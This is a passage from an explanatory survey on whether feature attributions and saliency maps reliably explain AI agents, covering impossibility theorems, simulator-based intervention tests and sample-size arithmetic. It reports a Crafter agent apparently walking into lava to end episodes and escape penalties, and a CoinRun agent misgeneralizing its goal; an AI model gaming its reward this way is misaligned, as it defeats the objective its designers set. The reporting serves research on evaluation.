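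| Effect of moving 0.2 forward | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Effect of moving to $x = 3.5$ | −0.3125 | −0.3125 |

All these numbers are correct, but only the last two rows describe what would happen if the robot moved. A contribution compares the present position with a baseline, so its sign can change when the baseline does. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose $x_2$ is 4. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. The slope is −8 in both cases because the model hasn't changed.

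A slope describes only the effect of very small changes in a feature. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) instead recommends reporting the difference $f(x+h) - f(x)$ for a stated step $h$, since this is the exact change in the prediction for any model. In its example, using the slope to predict the effect of a one-unit step gives an error almost as large as the change itself.

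### The impossibility theorems

The lane shows that the sign of a contribution can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something stronger: for a large family of methods, no rule for reading the score, however clever, can guarantee better results than guessing. The family consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline,

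$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X),$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, either one reference input or a whole distribution, such as the training data. A method is linear if it scores features separately whenever they act separately. That is, if the model is a sum $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, then feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

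Interventional Shapley values have both properties. Integrated gradients, which add up the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, have them too under mild conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional Shapley values but don't prove them.

They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user sees only the score and must decide whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases near $x$. A rule $h$ gives the probability of answering "falls" for each possible score. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that fall. Someone who ignores the score and says "falls" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The theorem states that no rule can achieve a better total:

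$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around $x$, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second condition.

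The proof builds two models that get the same score. In both, a robot is at $x = 3$ and the neighbourhood runs from 2.5 to 3.5. The risk there rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in model A and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in model B. Between the near kerb and 2.5, each model's risk rises in a straight line from 0 to its value at 2.5. Both models have a risk of 0.5 at $x = 3$ and 0 at the baseline, so both get a score of +0.5. The user must draw the same conclusion from +0.5 for both models, so any increase in accuracy on one reduces accuracy on the other.

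The general proof shows that any behaviour near $x$ can occur with any score. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues work with one feature at a time, and completeness makes that feature's score equal to $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the slope of $f$ outside the neighbourhood of $x$ changes that average, and so the score, without affecting the model's behaviour near $x$. The same construction produces two models that behave identically near $x$ but have different scores.

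This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't imply that signs are wrong half the time for the models people train, because training may rarely produce pairs like A and B. Later papers have misreported the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both. Their own theorem is that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order.

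### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of feature scores. One is recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a better decision. They consider the simplest version of this question, which is whether the average output is higher just above the feature's current value or just below it. A and B differ in this respect, so a complete and linear score can't guarantee the right answer.

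The other use is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model should ignore. The user has to determine whether changing the feature leaves the model's output flat or moves it by at least $\epsilon$. A score of zero is not enough to determine this. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

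*Null importance* (2026) points out that feature scores can fail to show which way an outcome will move because the effects that a Shapley value averages can cancel out. Suppose a car's risk on a motorway in dry weather is 0 at normal speed and 0.4 at low speed, while in rain it is 0.6 at normal speed and 0.2 at low speed. Driving slowly then adds 0.4 to the risk in dry weather and subtracts 0.4 in rain. For a car driving slowly in rain, compared with one at normal speed in dry weather, the Shapley value of low speed is therefore exactly 0, even though speeding up to normal speed in the rain would triple the risk.

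Scores designed for recourse have a further problem. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no single attribution method can always point to a useful change and also vary smoothly with the input. In the lane, a robot just short of the middle should step back and one just past it should go on. A score that moves smoothly from "back" to "on" must pass through zero, where it points in neither direction, although either move would help. One remedy they discuss is to return a set of attributions, which here would contain both directions.

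### Experiments on trained networks

To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and explained 20 test examples per network. They found the true direction by querying the network on 20 copies of the example, with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. The correct answer was "up" if the average output was higher on the copies where the feature was larger. For spurious features, they checked whether the same moves made the output vary more than usual. They tried 40 thresholds for turning a score into a decision.

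SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all these experiments. Poor training doesn't explain the result, because the networks were mostly good, with an average accuracy of 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks. Moves of anywhere from 1% to 50% of the range gave similar results. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline of each feature's minimum than with a baseline of zeros, but a user would have had no way to know this in advance.

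Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for the gradient at an example to predict how the output changes a little further away. The tests covered changes near the example, so they suited methods that use only the model's behaviour there.

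These experiments separate direction from sensitivity, and more recent work supports that distinction. *φ-Table* (2025), which summarises SHAP values over a whole data set, found that some highly ranked features had no clear positive or negative effect overall. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of those features. Scores computed for each input predicted direction better than global scores did, even after controls for how active the features were. They also predicted importance better without those controls, but with them the advantage disappeared, and in one part of the network it reversed. So a method that passes a test of importance still needs a test of direction.

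### What simpler models and added assumptions change

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, but even there the sign of a feature's score doesn't show which way the outcome will move as the feature increases. The random walker's risk is $1 - 0.1x$, so a step to the right lowers it. Yet at position 3 the interventional score for $x$ was +0.2, which is positive because the walker is to the left of the average position, 5. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover the true slope of −0.1 by dividing the score by the distance from the average, $3 - 5 = -2$.

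Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed and at least 2, and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of these curves. The proof assumes a baseline in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1. For example, if $f(x) = x^2 - x$ and the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the score at $x = 1$ is −0.64, but the slope is +1.

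Yet the score of −0.64 is enough to find the slope if the user knows the baseline and that the model has the form $ax^2 - x$. The user can then work out that $a = 1$, and so that the slope is +1. The score doesn't supply the model's form, so the user has to know it already.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues turn this into a general theory. They start with the set of models the user considers possible and keep those that match the explained model's output at $x$. An explanation is informative if it rules out a pattern of predictions at other points that the remaining models would otherwise allow. Under this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the user knows a maximum depth. More explanations don't help with unlimited trees, because a flexible enough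 model can match any finite number of them while its predictions elsewhere remain unconstrained.

SHAP can also fail for simple models if the data are restricted. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, as in the walker's log, and functions that are constant within each cell of a grid. Once the functions are adjusted to average zero, SHAP becomes uninformative because changing a model where there are no data can change the scores without affecting any prediction on real inputs.

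Using the gradient also requires assumptions about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, but how small depends on the model, because a smooth function can be flat at $x$ and have a bump right beside it. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when the user knows a limit on how steep the model can be. They become informative if the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

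That second limit shows how far a slope can be trusted. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x+h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2,$$

so the slope gives the correct direction for any move shorter than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. In the lane, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the slope at $x = 1$ is 0.5, so the guarantee covers moves of less than 2 metres. At exactly 2 metres the robot is at $x = 3$, where the risk is 0.75 again, and beyond that it falls. The fitted direction of risk that Davoodi and Komeili use is closer to a slope than to a contribution. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't cover it, but it needs a similar limit before anyone can extend it to longer moves.

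### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can measure the effect of a move directly instead of inferring it from a score. Two queries, one at $x = 3$ and one at $x = 3.2$, show whether moving between those positions lowers the model's output. This requires no assumptions about the model's form, and the answer is exact if the output is deterministic.

A question about a whole range of changes takes more work. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a model's output, starting from zero, reaches at least $\epsilon$ anywhere when $p$ features each rise by up to $\delta$. They query $n$ random points in the range and say "sensitive" if any output is above zero. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, their formula for the sensitivity of this test is

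$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one feature needs 5 queries for a sensitivity above 90%, and ten features need about 22,000. The formula underestimates the number of queries needed, however, because it assumes that the high output lies away from the edge of the range. If the output is above zero only in one corner, the 2 drops out of the formula, and one feature needs 11 queries while ten need about 22 million. Searching every combination of features therefore soon becomes impractical, although testing one feature at a time takes few queries.

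Some combinations are also impossible for the person. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) therefore queries only changes that the person could make. A feature's score is the share of allowed changes to it that lead to the desired decision. In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or none leads to approval, but reducing it to one doesn't, so this feature scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

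Cheon and colleagues also give an example from a credit data set in which each of SHAP's top four features either could not be changed or could not reverse the decision. Their score instead identified monthly income and the number of credit lines. The score doesn't show how far or in which direction to change a feature, but the queries it is based on do.

### What it costs when the outcome is a long-run risk

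An engineer can query a network's estimate of an agent's risk just as easily, but that tests only the estimate. Finding the actual risk in a given state means running the agent from that state many times and counting failures, because each run, or episode, shows only whether the agent failed.

To compare two states with risks $p_1$ and $p_2$, suppose the engineer wants the true difference to be at least twice its standard error. With independent runs, this takes about

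$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes from each state. For the random walker at positions 3 and 4, with risks of 0.7 and 0.6, that is 180. For the walker that steps right 90% of the time it is about 4,100, because both risks are tiny.

Using the same random numbers for both states can reduce the number of runs needed. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting the sensors of robot teams, uses this technique to compare settings because it lowers the variance of the difference when paired outcomes tend to agree. Suppose both walkers follow the same coin tosses. The walker from 4 stays one step to the right of the walker from 3 until one of them finishes. If the walker from 4 falls, the walker from 3 has already fallen, so their outcomes differ only when the walker from 3 falls and the walker from 4 escapes, which happens in 10% of pairs. About 36 pairs then give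 the same precision as 180 independent runs from each position, and no pair gives a difference in the wrong direction.

Sharing random numbers between runs matters even more when estimating a slope, because the difference in outcomes is divided by the size of the move. *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization* (2026) shows that independent runs can make the variance very large when the move is small, while shared random numbers keep it below a fixed bound in the setting studied. Part of the problem remains for a yes-or-no outcome such as a collision, because each difference between paired outcomes still counts as a whole failure, even though a smaller move makes such differences less frequent.

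Rare failures take many more episodes to measure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that being confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes. After 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, showing that a change halves a risk of that size would take about 2.6 million independent episodes from each state.

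Uesato and colleagues trained a network on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. In the median case, they then found a failure of the humanoid in 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and of a simulated driving agent in 5 instead of 1,000. To estimate the overall failure rate, they also started more runs from dangerous conditions and gave each failure less weight to compensate. The reduction in episodes depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to the earlier versions.

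However, choosing dangerous starting conditions doesn't help compare two particular states, because the comparison fixes where each run starts. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) instead makes dangerous transitions more likely at each step and builds on the same kind of weighting. This method could work from a fixed state, but only if the engineer can control the simulator's transitions.

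## Can changing the simulated world test an explanation?

In a simulator, researchers can test an explanation by changing the world around an agent. If the explanation implies that a change should alter the agent's behaviour or its chance of failing, they can make the change and see whether it does. Researchers have tested few explanations of agents this way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental support. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

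In one of the three experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route from its training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its usual moves. By contrast, another explanation claimed that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this claim unfalsifiable. A narrower version could be tested, for instance that the agent fires just as often when a real enemy takes the diver's place.

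To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B.$$

Here $X$ is a set of things in the game, $R$ is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is its behaviour over many frames. Researchers then change $X$ and check whether the result fits the claim.

Researchers also need to change the game and not just the picture. Blurring a patch, or hiding most of the screen as insertion scores do, is a distortion, which changes pixels but not the game's state and usually produces a picture the game could never draw. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest intact, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A fat-hand intervention unintentionally changes other relevant things too, as teleporting the player might.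 Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which researchers can set any part of the state and let the game draw the new picture.

### Bricks, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall, including the tunnel, sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well as the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

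This is evidence against the human interpretation of the map, that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The map of the original frame may still be correct, because those pixels could have affected the output in that frame. The test also assumes that an agent that aims at tunnels would respond symmetrically, but training doesn't require that. An agent that had always dug on one side might have learned to aim only at tunnels on that side. Recording where the ball went would have been a more direct test of whether the agent aims at tunnels.

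Amidar is a game in which the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
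- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Over 50 samples of 1,000 steps, every change affected the reward, typically because the agent died early, yet the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it was without the change. With saliency maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, but they report p-values below 0.001 for three. Those p-values appear to treat 1,000 successive time steps as independent, which they are not. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

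In this case the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score damaged play. But the experiment shows that the strength of the saliency does not reveal how the agent uses the score or how well it will play. The agent may or may not use the score as a guide. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game never occurs in normal play, so the damage could come from an out-of-distribution input. A sharper test would show the agent the score from a later point on its usual route and check whether it made the moves that belong to that point.

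The last case study tested an impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues compared distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer and further away. For one of the five enemies, the object maps showed a correlation of −0.275 in normal play, meaning more saliency at shorter distances. When the researchers moved that enemy, the correlation was only −0.028. The contrast was clearer with the blurring method. Its correlations ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies in normal play, but moving them produced a weak effect in the same direction (−0.126) for only one.

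Closeness therefore does not seem to cause the saliency. Something that accompanies it in normal play, such as a particular part of the board, may cause it instead. This result again refutes the human reading, but it does not show that the agent fails to avoid enemies, because the researchers measured saliency after each move, not collisions. An agent that dodged every enemy would have given the same result if the saliency map did not show how it dodged them.

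### Watching the play instead of the map

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured how well agents play after a game is changed. Their tool, HackAtari, edits the memory of Atari games while they run. In Pong, saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball. But an agent could instead read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which also follows the ball. Hiding the opponent, or changing how it moves, makes agents play worse even though the ball is still visible.

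Most of HackAtari's changes make a game easier, since an agent might do worse on a harder game only because it is harder. Blüml and colleagues tested whether the altered games were easier for people. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 altered games, while most agents did much worse. Even the most robust type of deep agent lost more than half its performance on ten of them. A drop like this shows that the agent relied on something the change removed, but not what that was. The explanation for Pong also predicts how the agent will move. If researchers hold the opponent's paddle near the top of the screen, the agent's paddle should go up too.

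*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment in a task where one agent sends another a message. Replacing the message while holding the state fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. The paper limits its conclusion to that task and to messages that can occur in the same states.

Some researchers edit the state but don't run the simulator from it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a survival game in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent held an iron pickaxe and faced a diamond, and removed the pickaxe, the diamonds or both. In 95.6% of these states, the agent's estimate of future reward was highest when both were present, as the rule implies. This is good evidence about the estimate,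 but it doesn't show what the agent would do in the edited states or how much reward it would get. Naderi, Akherati and Chen also acknowledge that replacing diamonds with stone was not neutral, since the agent can mine stone.

The same study offers an explanation that the simulator could test more fully. In 69% of 10,000 episodes, the agent walked into lava, nearly always when its food, water or energy was low. It would have received small penalties for losing health if it ran out, but none for walking into lava, so Naderi and colleagues conclude that it was ending the episode to avoid the penalties. When they trained another agent with a penalty for death, the behaviour stopped. But that penalty would also have taught an agent that walked into lava by accident to be more careful. A better test would return the simulator to the moments before the agent walked into lava, refill its supplies,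 let the same policy continue, and count how often the agent still walked in.

### A protocol for a direction of risk

That procedure works for any claim that changing a feature would raise or lower risk. Davoodi and Komeili's walking robot is a good candidate, since their explanation implied that a higher angle and speed of the front leg led towards a fall. A test would go as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the time horizon and the definition of failure, and write down the predicted sign.
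2. Save the complete simulator state $s$. Make a copy $s'$ in which one feature has a different value that the robot could reach from $s$.
3. Restore $s$ without any change and check that the run continues as it did originally.
4. Run $n$ episodes from each state. The policy's weights stay fixed, but its actions can respond to the change.
5. Compare the observed failure rates, $\hat p$ from $s$ and $\hat p'$ from $s'$, using the 95% interval

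$$\hat p' - \hat p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p'(1-\hat p') + \hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If the whole interval is above zero, the change raised the risk in this simulator. If it is entirely below zero, a claim that the change is dangerous is false. If it contains zero, the test doesn't show whether the change raised or lowered the risk. Changing a feature that is harmless according to the explanation is also useful, because the explanation may be right about the leg but wrong to leave out the hip.

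The size of the change also matters. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a robot that always succeeded when a cup was moved 20 cm from its base position and always failed when it was moved 24 cm. A smaller change might have shown no effect, so researchers should try several sizes.

Restoring a state exactly is difficult because a snapshot can omit information that affects what happens next. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an environment in which software tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed rule to choose the actions. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence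 of random numbers. After this was restored too, every copy matched the original run. Such an omission has little effect on a failure rate averaged over freshly randomised episodes, but it makes any comparison with a single recorded run unreliable.

An unchanged control run can reveal such faults. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), a benchmark for robot-arm policies, replayed 293 runs without changing anything. Of these replays, 283 matched the original run exactly, and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction.

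### How many episodes it takes

Suppose the true failure rates are 5% from the present state and 7% from the changed one. The number of episodes needed from each state is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[\,p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\,]}{(p'-p)^2}.$$

Setting $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study then needs $7.85 \times 0.1126 / 0.0004$, or about 2,210, episodes from each state. Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases this to about 2,960. The looser standard used earlier, that the difference be twice its standard error, requires only 1,126 episodes from each state, but a study of that size would miss the difference about half the time. With 100 episodes from each state, the more dangerous state would look safer about 23% of the time, and the two would tie about 10% of the time.

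The cost grows quickly as failures become rarer, even if the proportional increase in risk stays the same:

| Failure rates | Episodes per state, 80% chance of detection | Episodes per state, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 120 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 2,960 |
| 0.5% and 0.7% | 23,400 | 31,300 |
| 0.05% and 0.07% | 235,000 | 315,000 |

Even after $n$ episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 300 safe episodes are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

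Checking a complete direction of risk takes more episodes than making a single comparison. The walking robot has 24 features, so comparing each with a shared baseline would take about 55,000 episodes if the tests had to distinguish rates like 5% and 7%. With 24 tests, researchers should also expect one or two false alarms even if none of the features mattered. They could reduce both problems by testing only the few features with the largest weights and a few that the explanation treats as negligible.

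Sharing random numbers between the two states can reduce the number of episodes needed. In the best case, every episode that fails from the safer state also fails from the more dangerous one, and about 385 pairs would be enough to tell 5% from 7%. Researchers can also stop as soon as the answer is clear, but they need a test designed for repeated checking. Checking the interval above after every episode and stopping when it excludes zero produces far more than 5% false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a suitable sequential test, which needs fewer trials when the two success rates are further apart. It compares two robot policies, but the same arithmetic applies to one policy started from two states. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests reached a decision, on average, well before the end of a planned batch of 1,000 trials.

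Far fewer runs can be enough when a single event decides the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026) investigates failures of software agents by restoring the state before an action, replacing that action, and comparing five continuations with five that keep the original. With five runs, each score can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. This may be precise enough to identify a mistake that ruined the task, but not to detect a rise in risk from 5% to 7%.

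### Changes that alter several things

Even in a simulator, it may be impossible to change one feature and nothing else. Raising the robot's leg also shifts its balance, and may put its foot through the ground unless something else moves. The lidar readings that Davoodi and Komeili set aside can be changed directly, to test how the policy responds to a faulty sensor, or by changing the ground, to test how it responds to different terrain. An explanation that gives lidar a large weight does not specify which of these responses the weight describes.

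Pakdamansavoji encountered this problem while testing an explanation. Changes to the robot's view, such as camera noise, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when they began during a movement than when they were present from the start. One explanation was that the arm had already completed part of the movement. If so, returning the arm and the policy's memory to their starting state, while leaving the view changed, should remove the benefit. It did for all ten policies, lowering success by 3.0 to 20.4 percentage points.

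Pakdamansavoji had also set a stricter test in advance, which required success after rewinding to come within 3 points of success when the change was there from the start. Only three of the ten policies passed. But besides altering the arm and memory, rewinding left fewer steps before the time limit. With equal time, nine of the policies came within 1.8 points. That check was exploratory, so it supports the explanation less strongly than a pass on the original test would have.

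Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, removed obstacles from simulated roads on which a self-driving car had crashed. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore did not prevent the crash, and a one-at-a-time test would have missed its role. Removing 1 and 3 together prevented the crash.

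The search for such combinations took between about 50 and 2,300 simulation runs on average, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. One run was enough to judge each combination because the simulations involved no chance; otherwise, each would have needed many episodes. Yaacov and colleagues count a failure as avoided if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it crashes into a different obstacle, whereas a claim about overall risk has to be based on every crash.

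### States that could not occur

Editing a state may create one that neither the world nor the policy could produce. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has slowed down while its drive stays idle. It argues that researchers should use changes that could happen and judge them on complete runs. It also argues that a verdict weakens as the edited run diverges from the original.

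Automated checks catch some impossible states. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), another robot benchmark, requires each changed scene to be physically stable, keep objects properly supported and visible, and introduce no unrelated contact. All 8,000 cases passed, but according to its documentation, passing doesn't show that a scene looks natural or that the robot can still complete the task. For *CALVIN-MAX*, a person also inspected 400 changed scenes and judged none infeasible and two unclear.

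To test whether changing a feature raises or lowers risk, researchers can most safely create the changed state by acting within the simulation. They could push the robot's leg or override a few of its actions, then count failures from the resulting state. That state is certainly possible, though other features will have changed too. Setting the feature directly isolates it better but risks creating an impossible state. If both methods show risk moving in the same direction, neither flaw is likely to explain the result.

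### When the simulator is wrong

These tests show only what happens in the simulator. Errors in the simulator don't necessarily invalidate a test of direction, because an error that adds the same amount to both failure rates leaves their difference unchanged. If the simulated rates are 5% and 7% and the real ones are 12% and 14%, the claim about direction is still true. But the difference can change sign if the error affects one state more than the other. For example, a simulated floor with too much grip might hide most of the danger of leaning forward but little of the danger of leaning back.

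Learned simulators, which predict outcomes from recorded examples instead of calculating the physics, have a more basic weakness, which is that they can predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one such model 484 sequences of robot actions that were confirmed failures. It rated 79% of them as more like successes than failures. Its average rating for successful actions was only 0.002 higher than for failures, so it could hardly have detected a change in risk. Further training on verified failures and successes lowered the figure from 79% to 30% and made the model better at telling the two apart. On another set of tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

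*WorldFailBench* compares how often different policies fail in learned simulators and in a reference simulator. Across five policies, two sets of reference results had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other. The correlation with the reference results was 0.40 for the best of seven learned simulators and −0.10 for the worst.

A few real trials can measure a simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run $n$ trials both on a real robot and in a matching simulation, then run $N$ more in simulation only. One version of their estimate of real performance is

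$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one. The second term corrects the simulator's average error. This saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials needed for an equally precise answer, although Badithela and colleagues also found a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. For a direction of risk, each trial would have to include both the original and the changed state, so that the correction applied to the difference between them. Someone would then have to put a real robot into the more dangerous state many times.

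Researchers cannot test an explanation by experimenting on patients, but they can use a second simulator to find some mistakes. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) starts with simulated casualties for whom a trained model predicts death. Its method finds a treatment and a time to give it that would change the prediction to survival, then gives that treatment in Pulse, a physiology simulator that uses nothing from the model. If the casualty still dies in Pulse, the explanation has failed a test that the model's own outputs could not have provided. If the casualty survives, the result's relevance to a real patient depends on how accurately Pulse reproduces the injury and the treatment.

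## How are test cases with known answers built, and what do they show?

A simulator answers one question at a time, and a small difference in risk can take thousands of episodes to detect. Researchers can avoid much of this work by building a case whose correct explanation they know before they apply any explanation method. There are three main ways to do it:

| What the researcher builds | What this makes known | What stays unknown |
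|---|---|---|
| An environment with chosen rules | How each action changes the state, what it earns and when a run fails | What an agent trained there has learned |
| An agent with a hand-written rule or a planted fault | Why the agent acts as it does, as far as the rule or fault goes | The effect on risk, unless the environment's rules are known too |
| A trained model whose inputs have removable parts | How much the output changes when each part disappears | Why it changes, and what other alterations would do |

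### The designer's rule and the agent's rule

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software that lets gradients pass through every step of the computation. It reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, as if the joystick did nothing. This happened because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so an infinitely small push has no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole number with a smooth approximation, the gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which agrees with the console's wiring.

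The test therefore checks the sign of an explanation as well as its location. But Maier and colleagues already knew where the gradient had been lost when they chose the repair. They also point out that these gradients explain the console, not an agent playing on it.

An agent may learn a different rule from the one its designer intended. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) put the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to miss it and run on to the end of the level, so it had apparently learned to move right. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. A researcher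 who assumed that the coin explained the agent's moves would pass a method that credited the coin and fail one that correctly left it out.

More varied training can make the two rules match. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained agents with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents could then cope with coins anywhere in the level.

High accuracy doesn't show what a model has learned either. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A faithful explanation of that network would leave out those objects, and a grader who relied on the labelling rule would mark it down. *Position* (2024) raises the same objection to this kind of ground truth and adds that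 one decision may have several equally valid explanations.

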